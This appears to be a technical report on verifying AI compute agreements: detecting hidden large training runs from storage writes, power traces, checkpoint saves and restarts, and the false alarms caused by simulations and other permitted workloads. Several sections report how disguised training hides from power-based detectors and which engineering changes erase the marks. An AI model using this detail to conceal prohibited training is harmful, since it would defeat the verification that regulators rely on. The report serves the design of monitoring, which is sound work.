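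The result can also depend on which part of the record someone analyses. In a 24-hour record of a fluid simulation, FTIO found no period because a few unusually large writes interrupted the pattern. In the first 15.6 hours of the same record, it found a period of 77 minutes with 85 per cent confidence. A verifier could try many windows, but each extra attempt makes a chance match more likely. A clear period is also not specific to AI training, because many scientific programs, including this simulation, write at regular intervals.

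FTIO's own recorder runs with the job, but Tarraf and colleagues say that monitoring data from the file system could replace it. Liu (2016), in *Server-side Log Data Analytics for I/O Workload Characterization and Coordination*, used only such data for storage traffic on Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose storage controllers recorded their throughput every two seconds. Liu's first program, IOSI, compared this record with the scheduler's list of jobs to find when a given application had run, then extracted the bursts that recurred from one run to the next. A later program, AID, could also identify heavy users of storage that had not been specified in advance. Neither program required software on the computing servers, but both relied on an accurate list of jobs, which an operator hiding a training run could falsify.

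The records that centers keep by default may be too coarse for any of these methods. *IOSage* (2026) uses logs from Darshan, a common monitoring tool that stores totals for each file a job uses. These totals largely hide periodic behaviour. A job that writes one terabyte at the end of two hours would have nearly the same total as one that writes the same amount in small bursts every two minutes.

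### Who holds the records, and whether a verifier could trust them

VAST can compare clusters at several cloud providers because they all use its storage. A cloud provider could collect the same data for its own customers, as Lablup and its partners did. Some large developers run their own storage. ByteDance keeps its checkpoints on its own installation of HDFS, an open-source file system, and Meta used its in-house Tectonic system for Llama 3. An outside supplier might not have records of those clusters, so a verifier would depend on the operator for them.

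VAST also has a commercial interest in the results. It competes with companies that sell faster storage, and Lockwood uses the data to argue that buyers need less speed than some of those companies claim. That is a reason to be careful with his advice on how much bandwidth to buy. But VAST's commercial interest gives him no obvious motive to invent regular write bursts, which also appear in the ByteDance and Lablup records.

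For a commercial customer under a domestic regulator, records from the storage supplier may be good enough, especially if the regulator can compare them with the cloud provider's own counts, because an operator would then have to falsify both in the same way. In an agreement between rival governments, the inspected state could control the supplier, the cloud provider and the operator, so the verifier would need its own device on the storage network.

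Some clusters, such as Lablup's, carry training, storage and management traffic on physically separate networks, so a device on the storage links could count bytes in each direction without touching the exchange of gradients. The device would need to cover every route to storage. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), about training the Apertus model on a Swiss supercomputer, describes sending checkpoints to hard disks while the training data stayed on faster solid-state drives. A device on only the links to the solid-state drives would miss the checkpoints. A device on the storage network would also miss copies that stay inside the servers or travel to other servers over the training network. The devices that Baker and colleagues propose for intercepting data between chips would have to detect those copies.

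A device could also read the header of each storage message, which gives the type of operation but not the data. In *Discovery of Application Workloads from Network File Traces*, Yadwadkar, Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained a statistical model to recognise programs by the order of these operations. It could identify many of them from a random fifth of the record. Their 2010 tests covered ordinary tasks such as file copying and database benchmarks, and nobody appears to have tried the method on AI training. The method needs examples of each workload first, and encrypting the headers would defeat it.

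Reading complete messages would reveal far more than a verifier needs. A checkpoint contains the whole model, so a verifier whose device copied the traffic could obtain the weights, which the operator most wants to protect. An operator would have good reason to insist on hardware that can export only byte counts and times, and to inspect it before installation. From that data, the verifier could still estimate the number of parameters and learn how often the job saves and when it fails, which some developers treat as trade secrets.

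## Identifying training from power measurements

A verifier without access to the storage network would need another way to recognise training, and the most obvious is to measure power. Four studies from 2026 tested this with current probes, counters on the chip or simulated meter readings. All four report high detection rates, but they rely on rapid changes in activity within or between training steps, not on checkpoints or restarts, which are much rarer.

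### Tests on single processors and servers

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 processor and took about 10 million readings per second. They made 930 five-second recordings, of which 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other computing. The AI recordings used 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. In tests on models absent from its training data, their classifier assigned 97 per cent of recordings to the right class.

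The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update at the end of each step, when the processor changes the weights. Memory speed limits this operation, so the current briefly becomes quieter. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but in a large run with 20-second steps, about three in four recordings of this length would contain none. A verifier could record for longer, but large runs often divide the optimizer state among the replicas, which shortens the update on each processor. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, whereas a real service also generates text.

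Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings only once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia processors, covering power, temperature, utilisation, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic to and from the processor. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine processor models, with at most eight processors in one server. Their classifier correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training.

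That false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. One processor produces 2,880 such windows a day, so about 88 would be false alarms. The operator's software could also falsify the counters, so the method needs chips that protect the readings from tampering.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Scher and Thiergart's idea of recording permitted work and then looking for departures from it. Kimpson fitted a model to recordings of one H200 generating text, reading prompts or sitting idle, with no examples of training. Kimpson then ran the model as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings that included 188 complete episodes of hidden training, the shortest lasting 5.1 seconds. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

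The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the processor was idle for more than eight of those hours. The test included only 28.5 minutes of text generation. The monitor raised no false alarms in that time, but a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour is still consistent with that result. An alarm means only that the processor did something undeclared. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time.

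This method depends on complete recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out both idling and prompt reading, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time, which a verifier would notice. With a different gap in the recordings, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work that would have revealed the gap. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording and test the monitor with known training. The language model in these tests had only 168 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about large systems.

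All three studies also tested disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp detected at least 99 per cent of recordings for three of four disguises that were not in their classifier's training data. For the fourth, they detected 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, but adding a second test raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari detected an average of 95.2 per cent across most new disguises, but only 43 to 87 per cent when the designer of the disguise knew how the classifier worked. Kimpson detected at least 99.9 per cent of windows, but did not test the kind of disguise that worked best in the other two studies.

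### Following the step rhythm in a facility's power record

A verifier is more likely to have a meter on a rack or a building's supply than a probe on every processor. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses simulated data to test a detector that works from such a meter's readings. In each five-minute record, one main job, either training or inference, accounts for 90 per cent of the peak computing power, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The simulated training uses Ko and Zhu's model, with steps of about a second.

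A regular cycle produces a peak in the record's spectrum, as regular saves do in FTIO's analysis of storage traffic. But real steps do not keep a constant length. One overheating processor or congested network link can slow the whole job for seconds or hours, which moves the peak and smears it across the spectrum. The detector therefore follows the peak as it moves:

1. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each.
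2. In each frame, it compares the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz with that frame's median. The score *L* of a frequency is the natural logarithm of this ratio.
3. It looks for the line through the 36 frames that collects the highest total score, and subtracts one point whenever the line moves to a neighbouring frequency.

The final score is

*V* = (sum of *L* along the line − number of moves) / 36

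A move is worthwhile only if it gains more than one point, which requires a frequency about 2.7 times as strong in one frame or somewhat stronger in several. The line can therefore follow a gradual change in step length, but it can't jump to the strongest frequency in each frame. There are 23³⁶ possible lines. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the detector its name, finds the best one quickly by keeping only the best line so far to each frequency.

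The researchers set the alarm threshold at about 0.91 so that 1 per cent of the inference records would exceed it. The detector found every training run when the step frequency typically wandered by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96 per cent when it wandered by 1.5 hertz. A test for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent of perfectly steady runs but only 23 per cent of those that wandered by 0.4 hertz.

These results depend on a meter that takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33 per cent. The simulated meter did not filter out frequencies too high for its sampling rate, and the distorted copies they left in the record helped the detector. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings per second.

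Some of the largest runs may have steps too long for this search range. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 6.2 seconds per step for Llama 3 corresponds to 0.16 hertz, and the 20-second steps in Meta's largest tests to 0.05 hertz. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. Each frame holds 16 steps when steps last one second. To hold 16 steps of 20 seconds, a frame would have to last 320 seconds, and the whole record about 100 minutes. Faster power swings within a long step might also be regular enough to detect, but the simulations do not include them.

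The study tested eight disguises at 46 settings, and the detector found at least 95 per cent of training records at 43 of them. The most effective disguise hid 73 per cent of five-minute records. It did not slow the processors, but the training needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result, or 81 per cent more after the researchers tuned it. They measured this increase on a model with only 30 million parameters, so it may differ for a frontier model.

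### Step cycles compared with saves and restarts

The simulated training consists of one step after another. Neither the equations nor the simulation appendix includes checkpoint pauses or restarts after faults, even though some records cover 24 hours. This omission probably has little effect on the results, because at Llama 3's failure rate of about eight a day, ten-minute stops would disturb at most about 24 of the day's 288 five-minute windows.

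The hardware studies do not test these signs either. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings are too short to contain a series of saves, and their probe does not respond to changes slower than 34 cycles per second, so it could not measure how far power falls in a long pause. Rahman and Tajdari's runs lasted less than three minutes on average. Their classifier uses the growth in memory use during a job's first 30 seconds. This growth would happen again after a restart, but they did not test restarts. Some of Kimpson's fine-tuning runs included checkpoint evaluation, but Kimpson counted them as ordinary training.

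Training steps are frequent, which gives researchers a practical reason to concentrate on them. If each step takes one second, a five-minute record contains about 300 steps. The table shows how long a verifier would have to wait for 300 of each of the other events.

| Event | Number in five minutes | Number in a day | Time needed for 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-second step | 300 | 86,400 | 5 minutes |
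| 6.2-second step | 48 | 13,900 | 31 minutes |
| 20-second step | 15 | 4,320 | 100 minutes |
| Save every ten minutes | 0.5 | 144 | 50 hours |
| Unexpected restart at Llama 3's rate | 0.03 | 7.8 | 39 days |

A single restart is much more distinctive than a single step, and it remains visible in one-minute averages, which hide the step cycles and most short saves. Restarts may be the only one of these signs available to a verifier who has only such averages.

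Checkpoint saves are frequent but hard to use for identifying training. A verifier could apply the line-tracking method to them, but a frame covering 16 saves at ten-minute intervals would last 160 minutes, and the method would need a record of about two days. At Llama 3's failure rate, only 42 per cent of frames that long would have no unexpected restarts, and each restart shifts the timing of all later saves. If the operator saves asynchronously, the saves might also cause no measurable dips in power.

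### Accumulating evidence over days

A training run lasts for weeks, so a verifier can combine many weak observations. It can't rely on a single window exceeding the threshold, because a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window would produce about three false alarms a day at a facility running only permitted work.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a sequential test, which updates the total evidence after each window and can stop at any time. It first compares a window's score with the scores of 5,000 inference windows. If *n* of them score at least as high, the window's *p*-value is

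*p* = (1 + *n*) / 5,001

The test converts this to a multiplier

*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

and multiplies the running total, which starts at 1, by *e*. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 1,000. A window that scores higher than 99 per cent of inference windows multiplies the total by about 5, while a typical inference window multiplies it by about 0.7. The highest possible multiplier is 35, so two extremely clear windows would be enough for an alarm.

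During permitted work, the multiplier averages no more than 1, so the total behaves like a gambler's money in a game with fair or slightly unfavourable odds. If it starts at 1, its chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In the simulations, 3 of 2,000 inference records produced a false alarm within a day, which is consistent with that limit.

The researchers applied the test to day-long records of the most effective disguise. It detected 44 per cent of runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching for longer would not help. The test detected every run within six hours when they used another disguise, which hid 55 per cent of individual windows.

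Training was present from the start in these simulations, but under continuous monitoring it could begin after a long period of permitted work. A day of permitted work reduces the total to about 10⁻²⁴, and even very clear training would then take about 90 minutes to trigger an alarm. After a month of permitted work, it would take more than a day and a half. A verifier could limit this delay by starting a new test every day, but each test could produce a false alarm, and the chance of at least one over a year would be up to 31 per cent for each site.

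The guarantee also holds only if false alarms in different windows are independent. If a permitted job has a regular rhythm, all its windows may score highly, and the test will count the same coincidence hundreds of times. A verifier would need long records of permitted work at the facility to find out how often this happens.

The same approach could work for restarts. Suppose that training causes an average of λ₁ long drops in power per day and permitted work causes λ₀. If the drops are independent, then after *n* drops in *t* days the evidence in favour of training is

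(λ₁/λ₀)ⁿ × exp(−(λ₁ − λ₀) × *t*)

For Llama 3, λ₁ is 7.76. The time needed to reach a total of 1,000 depends heavily on λ₀, as the table shows.

| Similar drops per day in permitted work | Approximate time to reach 1,000 during training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 hours |
| 2 | 35 hours |
| 4 | 5 days |
| 6 | 29 days |

None of the four studies measured λ₀. Related faults would also make the evidence less reliable than the formula implies, because several drops might have a single cause. But the example shows that a few restarts a day could be enough to identify a large run within a week if similar drops are uncommon in permitted work.

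### Estimating the amount of computation

A verifier who recognises a training rhythm still does not know how much computation the run performs. Baker and colleagues propose estimating the total from power meter readings and comparing it with the declared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work this comparison could miss.

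Power measurements are hard to interpret because the energy used per operation varies. On Nvidia A100 processors, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format. Even when the verifier knows that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so the energy needed for the same amount of declared work can vary twofold.

The paper expresses the undetectable amount as β, a fraction of the declared work that the processor could do in the same period at full capacity. Two limits apply: hidden work must fit within the uncertainty about energy, and it must fit into the processor's remaining time. If declared work uses a fraction *h* of capacity, the measured values give approximately

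β = the smaller of 2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − *h*)

The worst case is *h* = 0.42, where β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the processor can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This upper bound is deliberately cautious, but Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity in an experiment.

Re-running the declared work would reduce the bound to 0.34 if the verifier also knew the processor's clock speed, but no currently deployable method can establish that speed independently. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the processor's idle power, the bound falls to 0.059. Total energy alone is therefore a weak check on hidden computation, and the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose depends heavily on re-running declared work. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the bound for individual processors, not for a whole facility.

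### The missing cluster measurement

None of these studies used an external meter to measure a training job spread across many servers. A single processor is a poor substitute because it has no other processors to wait for. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, the step cycle changed the power by only a few watts. The facility simulation team plans to measure several processors together but does not yet have the equipment. The team also built its inference model from published descriptions of how inference services work and has not compared it with measured power.

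A useful test of saves and restarts would have to last much longer than a test of step cycles. A week of training at Llama 3's scale would include about 1,000 saves (one every ten minutes) and 54 unexpected restarts. Researchers should measure power at least four times per second, both at the racks and where the site connects to the grid, and use the job's log to identify the cause of each drop in power. They would also need an equally long record from a large inference service, to find out how often permitted work produces drops of the same depth and length.

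## Other workloads that produce the same bursts and gaps

Any long computation that keeps its progress in memory has to save that progress, and any job whose processors depend on one another stops when one of them fails. Both apply to large AI training runs, but also to several kinds of work that an agreement would probably permit.

### Scientific simulations

A simulation of a plasma or a galaxy divides space among thousands of processors, which exchange results as they advance together through simulated time. The closest published match to a large training run is Frontier-E, a simulation of the history of the universe on 9,000 servers of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) reports that it saved a checkpoint of 150 to 180 terabytes after each of its 625 steps. The servers first wrote to their own drives, which took tens of seconds, and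 background processes then moved the files to global storage and deleted old checkpoints. Frontier-E's developers expected an interruption every few hours, and large training runs use the same layered method for the same reason.

The timing also resembles that of AI training. The Frontier-E run took 196 hours and saved every 19 minutes on average. At the recorded speeds of 0.75 to 3.7 terabytes per second, each drain took between 40 seconds and four minutes, or 4 to 21 per cent of the average interval. The range was 4.8 to 22.2 per cent in the middle half of the training jobs that Lockwood identified for VAST Data. A verifier who divided the size of Frontier-E's checkpoints by 14 bytes per parameter would infer a training run for a model with 11 to 13 trillion parameters.

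Power probably dipped at each save as well, though this is inferred from the timings rather than measured. The processors had finished their calculations before each write began, and storage operations took 5.1 hours in total, or 29 seconds per step.

Older simulations had similar patterns. *Periodic I/O scheduling for super-computers* (Aupy, Gainaru and Le Fèvre, 2017) lists the four applications that wrote the most data on Argonne's Intrepid supercomputer in 2011. One of them, a plasma simulation, computed for 7,554 seconds and then wrote 34.3 terabytes. At Intrepid's peak storage speed, the write would take six and a half minutes and the cycle would repeat every 2.2 hours, almost exactly the interval in the longest stage of Lablup's training run. In the paper's model, a job can't resume computing until its write ends, as in a blocking save.

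*2HOT* (2013), which describes another cosmology program, reports six-minute saves every four hours and a failure about every 80 hours. The Young/Daly rule gives the same interval:

√(2 × 0.1 × 80) = 4 hours

Simulations also stall across the whole machine. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) notes that when one processor fails in a job with coordinated checkpoints, the rest of the machine stays idle. *Application Checkpoint and Power Study on Large Scale Systems* (Fan, 2021) measured power while scientific benchmarks ran on Mira, Intrepid's successor. Saving checkpoints changed the average power of most runs very little. The largest reduction was 3.6 per cent, in a run that saving made 20 per cent longer. If all the extra time went into saving, the machine still drew about 78 per cent of its usual power during saves, so the dips were shallow. Mira had no graphics processors, and the dips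 may be deeper on machines that do, like Frontier.

Variation in the size and timing of saves could help a verifier recognise a simulation. Full checkpoints of a given AI model are all the same size, whereas those of the Frontier-E simulation varied by up to a fifth. Frontier-E's early steps took only a few minutes each, so the time between its saves must have grown considerably by the end. But a simulation on a fixed grid could write equal volumes at equal intervals.

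The volume written per processor may also help distinguish simulations from training, because a simulation has to save the state of every processor, while a training job saves only one replica. The Frontier-E simulation wrote 4.2 to 5 gigabytes per processor, and the Llama 3 training run wrote about 0.35. But Lablup's smaller training run wrote 2.6 gigabytes per processor and the plasma simulation wrote only 1.0, so this measure would misclassify some jobs.

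The type of site doesn't establish whether a workload is a large AI training run either. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer with 10,752 AI processors. Alps serves many scientific fields as well as large-scale machine learning, and its operators propose adding inference services.

### AI work that an agreement might permit

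Fine-tuning that updates all of a model's weights uses the same steps as training from scratch, so it can produce all the same signs. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of measured power traces, includes fine-tuning jobs in which computation largely paused during each checkpoint and power dropped to a plateau near that of a processor that is active but not calculating. The published traces of large clusters contain no such direct measurement of a checkpoint dip, and this one comes from work that many agreements would allow.

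Fine-tuning methods such as LoRA train a small set of additional weights and leave the original ones unchanged, so their regular saves can be tiny. When Morris and colleagues used LoRA on a model with 8 billion parameters, the highest write rate, 5.3 gigabytes per second, came when the software exported the model with the additional weights merged into the original ones.

Recommender models, which choose the posts or advertisements a user sees, also train on large clusters, and blocking saves interrupt their training too. They often read a continuous stream of user records, so their read traffic is probably heavier than a language-model run's. Much of a recommender model consists of lookup tables for users and items, which may use a different optimizer, so the figure of 14 bytes per parameter may not apply.

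Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it generate responses, scoring them and adjusting its weights based on the scores. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) divides each update into four phases: generating responses, calculating their probabilities, training, and transferring the new weights to the generation software. Each phase places different demands on the hardware, as the paper's average power readings on 32 H100s show. A few long responses can leave processors that have finished theirs waiting. The power record would therefore contain many stalls unrelated to checkpoints.

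If the weight transfer goes through shared storage, each update would add a write of about two bytes per parameter, a seventh the size of a full checkpoint. By contrast, the small game-playing program that Morris and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning wrote almost nothing.

Batch inference runs a finished model over a large collection of documents with no user waiting. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) explains that inference power is high while the model reads prompts, lower while it generates text, and lowest when the processor is idle. A site's total demand depends on how these states line up across processors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* acknowledges that a batch job could align them closely enough to trigger a detector of training steps. But the job's writes would be small, since a million tokens per second at about four bytes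 each is only four megabytes per second. A failed server also would not stop the other replicas.

### Routine operations

No measured traces support the following descriptions, which are inferences from how the systems work.

When a company replaces the model behind a service, every replica reads the new weights. If 100 replicas of a 405-billion-parameter model each fetched a separate 16-bit copy, they would read 81 terabytes in total. Power might rise soon afterwards, as it does after a fault restart. But the service doesn't write regular checkpoints before or after the reads, and operators usually update replicas in groups so that users can keep sending requests.

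Inference services also store cached attention data, the intermediate results that save a model from reprocessing the earlier part of a conversation. Moving this cache between memory and storage produces reads and writes. Their size and timing depend on user activity, and the processors don't need to stop at the same time.

Backups can produce large writes at the same time every day, but the processors continue working.

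Planned maintenance and curtailment (when a site reduces its power use at a utility's request) are harder to distinguish from a fault. Either can shut down an entire inference service. Its servers must reload the model before they can work, so the outage ends with a burst of reads followed by a rise in power. The utility's records could confirm a curtailment, and the operator could give the verifier its maintenance schedule in advance.

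### What job classifiers can distinguish

Supercomputer centers classify jobs to improve efficiency and find misuse. Scientific jobs are suited to this because their power use changes as they alternate between calculation, memory access and storage (*LPV Control for Dynamic Power Capping in High-Performance Computing under Mixed Workloads*, 2026). *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) describes a method for identifying the programs on an entire rack from one power sensor, without knowing how many are running. A verifier would need a similar method, but a method that recognizes known programs may not recognize training in general.

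In 2022, Tang, Chen and colleagues published labelled records of 3,430 jobs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* and invited other researchers to identify which of 26 neural-network designs each job was running. Each sample covered about 60 seconds of readings from seven processor sensors, including power, temperature and memory use. One of the initial classifiers, which used only the relationships between the sensors, reached 93 per cent accuracy on samples from the middle of a job. On samples from the first minute, the best result among the same methods was 83 per cent. Tang and colleagues suggest that loading and preparing data may look much the same for every model.

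All the labelled jobs in the challenge were AI training, so this result does not show whether a classifier can distinguish training from a simulation or inference. A 60-second sample would also rarely include a checkpoint, and almost never a restart. Many jobs ran on several processors and produced several similar records. If records from one job were in both the training and test data, the reported accuracy would be higher than the classifier's accuracy on new jobs.

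Workloads grouped by one kind of measurement may not fall into the same groups under another. *Minos* (2026), a study of scientific, graph-analysis and machine-learning programs, found that groups based on processor performance counters did not match the programs' power patterns. A verifier with only a power meter would therefore need a classifier developed from power data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists workload classification as an unsolved problem.

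### Three signs together

Most routine operations reproduce only one of the marks, so a combination should exclude many of them. A verifier could require three signs:

- Writes of constant size occur at regular intervals.
- Power dips during each write.
- After each outage, one burst of reads precedes the return of power.

The table applies this test to each workload. Answers marked "Expected" are inferences, as are the answers for the last five workloads.

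| Workload | Regular, equal writes | Dip during each write | Reads before power returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific simulation | Yes, but size and interval can drift | Expected, but perhaps shallow | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | Expected | Yes | Expected |
| Recommender training | Expected | Expected with blocking saves | Expected |
| Reinforcement learning of a large model | Expected | Expected, among many other dips | Expected |
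| Batch inference | No | No | Only for a failed replica |
| Loading new weights across a fleet | No | No | Possibly |
| Moving cached attention data | No | No | No |
| Backups | Often daily | No | No |
| Maintenance or curtailment of an inference service | No | No | Yes |

There is good evidence that large training runs produce regular writes, because Lockwood, ByteDance and Lablup all recorded them. There is less evidence that processor use and power dip at the same time. Lablup recorded a fall in processor use during each save, and *LLM-PowerTrace* reports a corresponding fall in power only for fine-tuning.

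The order of events after an outage is partly an inference. Lockwood's storage records show the read burst at restarts, but he had no power data. Fan injected faults into benchmarks on Mira and found that power fluctuated more. Fan attributes this to recovery, in which the job reads its saved state and then repeats the lost calculations. The best published support for this sign therefore comes from scientific computing, which the test would ideally exclude.

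A restart may also leave no read burst on global storage. *DAOS for Extreme-scale Systems in Scientific Applications* (2017) describes a design in which a job resumes from a fast intermediate storage layer if its latest checkpoint is still there. Large training jobs can similarly resume from node-local copies, so a verifier who required a read burst after a restart would miss some of them.

The combination of checkpoint writes, cluster-wide stalls and fault restarts suggests a long, synchronized job with valuable state in memory. To distinguish training from simulation, a verifier would need other evidence, such as the step rhythm or the number formats in use. The Frontier-E simulation calculated mainly with 32-bit numbers and used 64-bit ones for long-range gravity, whereas language-model training does most of its arithmetic with 16 bits or fewer. Meters on power lines and storage links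 don't record number formats, so checking them would require access to the chips or the code.

### What an alarm would mean

The probability that an alarm is correct depends on the accuracy of the test and on how many sites break the rules. Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 sites for a month and 10 of them run large prohibited training jobs. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Sign | Chance at a site with prohibited training | Chance at any other site |
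|---|---|---|
| Regular, equal writes | 90% | 10% |
| Dip during each write | 70% | 15% |
| Reads before power returns | 80% | 20% |

If the signs are independent, all three appear at 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 50.4 per cent of the prohibited sites and 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.3 per cent of the others. The ratio of these percentages, called the likelihood ratio, is 168. Bayes' rule combines it with the odds before the measurement:

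odds after an alarm = odds before × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 10 to 990, so the posterior odds are about 1.7 to 1, or a probability of 63 per cent. The verifier would correctly flag about five sites, wrongly flag three, and miss five.

However, the signs are unlikely to be independent. A site running a large simulation that writes regularly will probably also have the dips and the reads after an outage. Suppose that 5 per cent of the other sites run permitted jobs that produce each sign as often as prohibited training does, and that the rest produce the signs rarely enough to keep the percentages in the table the same. All three signs would then appear together at 2.6 per cent of the other sites. The verifier would wrongly flag about 26 sites instead of three, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 19.

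| Share of sites with prohibited training | Chance that an alarm is correct if signs are independent | Chance if 5% of other sites run similar jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 2% |
| 1% | 63% | 16% |
| 5% | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 98% | 83% |

More signs of the same kind would hardly help. If a fraction *s* of the other sites run permitted work that is indistinguishable from training, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/*s*, which is 20 in this example. Watching for longer doesn't remove this limit, because a simulation that resembles training will probably continue to resemble it.

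Reliable information about each site would help more. If 1 per cent of sites break the rules, confirming and excluding all the similar permitted jobs would raise the chance that an alarm is correct from 16 to 82 per cent. But an operator could declare a prohibited training run as a climate simulation, so the verifier would have to check the declarations, for example by re-running part of the declared work, as Baker and colleagues propose.

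### From a long job to a frontier training run

Even a correct identification of training would not establish that a run exceeds a limit on computation. A common approximation for a language model is

training computation = 6 × parameters × tokens

An observer can estimate a model's parameter count from the size of its checkpoints, but not the number of tokens used in training. Suppose one company trains a 405-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens and another fine-tunes all the weights of the same model on 10 billion. Both jobs write 5.67-terabyte checkpoints, but the first takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and the second about 2.4 × 10²², or 1,500 times fewer.

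Parameter count is also a poor guide to computation for mixture-of-experts models, because a checkpoint contains all the weights, not only the ones active for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in the reinforcement-learning measurements, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. A verifier who used the full count in the formula would overestimate the computation about tenfold.

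The duration of a job and the depth of its power dips provide another estimate of its size. If each waiting processor reduces demand by 560 watts, as Jensen and colleagues assume, a 9-megawatt dip means that about 16,000 processors stopped together. With the 30 per cent reduction that Ko and Zhu assume, the same dip would mean about 43,000. Multiplying the number of processors by their maximum speed and the length of the run gives an upper limit on the computation. The actual amount depends on how efficiently the job used the hardware, and energy readings are a weak check on efficiency. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes the same difficulty at sites that may fine-tune models or train below a threshold, where its detector would also find the jobs but could not determine their size.

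An agreement would also have to define which computation counts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the boundary between training and inference may stop being reliable for regulation as more of a system's capability comes from inference and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning already combines training and inference. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* cites a measurement in which turning Olmo 3 32B, an open model, into a reasoning model took 17 times as much data-center energy as producing the version that follows instructions. Most of the difference came from generating responses. A limit that counted only weight updates would leave out most of that training work.

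## Engineering changes that weaken the marks

On 100,000 processors, restarts could take up more than half of a run's time. This gives developers a strong financial reason to shorten restarts, and utilities want developers to flatten the power swings. Both changes weaken the marks, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

### Shorter restarts

Keeping spare servers ready shortens each restart but doesn't reduce the number of restarts. Quirk and colleagues assume that a repair takes 24 hours, so a job without spares could wait that long. In their best configuration, every rack of 72 processors holds 8 in reserve, and 1.4 per cent of racks also stand idle. A fault still stops the whole job for about seven minutes, which a power meter would easily record. Saves almost disappear from the power record because each one pauses training for only 50 milliseconds, about the shortest change that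 can pass through the servers' power supplies.

Elastic training avoids the wait for a replacement by continuing on fewer processors. Google reported using it for Gemini 2.5, which it trained on its own AI chips, called TPUs. When a fault affects one group of chips, the others continue training. Salpekar and colleagues note that Google disclosed no further details. All the chips still stall briefly while the job detects the fault and reorganises.

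In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated such a system, assuming that each reorganisation takes tens of seconds. With 150,000 chips, elasticity raised the share of cluster time spent on useful work from 72 to 88 per cent. The simulation assumes a harsh failure rate of once a year per chip, nearly six times that of Llama 3's processors, so the job fails every three and a half minutes.

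A machine that replaces a failed one needs a current copy of the model's state. In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google attributed their higher share of productive training time to restoring this state from the memory of an intact replica. This method avoids the burst of reads from global storage that normally follows a fault.

### Replicas that keep working

Meta has combined elastic training with recovery from peers. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) explains that its earlier training software split the weights and optimizer state across all processors, which left no second copy to recover from. The newer software keeps a complete copy in each replica, so only the affected replica has to shut down after a fault. The open-source library torchft applies the same idea.

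Salpekar and colleagues tested the method on 98,000 H100 processors, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192. A failure has the following sequence:

1. The other replicas wait until a 60-second timer runs out, reconnect without the failed replica and repeat the interrupted step.
2. Eleven replicas continue training while the twelfth restarts.
3. The returning replica copies the latest state from the memory of healthy ones while they train the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step and applies the same update as the others, so it finishes with identical weights.

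Salpekar and colleagues report that this cuts the stall from ten minutes to three and raises effective training time from 44 to 80 per cent. The second figure assumes a failure every 18 minutes, with eight minutes at full strength and seven with eleven replicas:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80 per cent

The paper prints 11/18, which would give 68 per cent, but the correct fraction for 12 replicas is 11/12. The measured delays also totalled 4.7 minutes rather than three, because handling the failure took about three minutes and the replica's return added 100 seconds. With the longer delay, the same calculation gives 72 per cent. About 90 seconds of the delay came from power-smoothing software and a bug. Meta had found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test.

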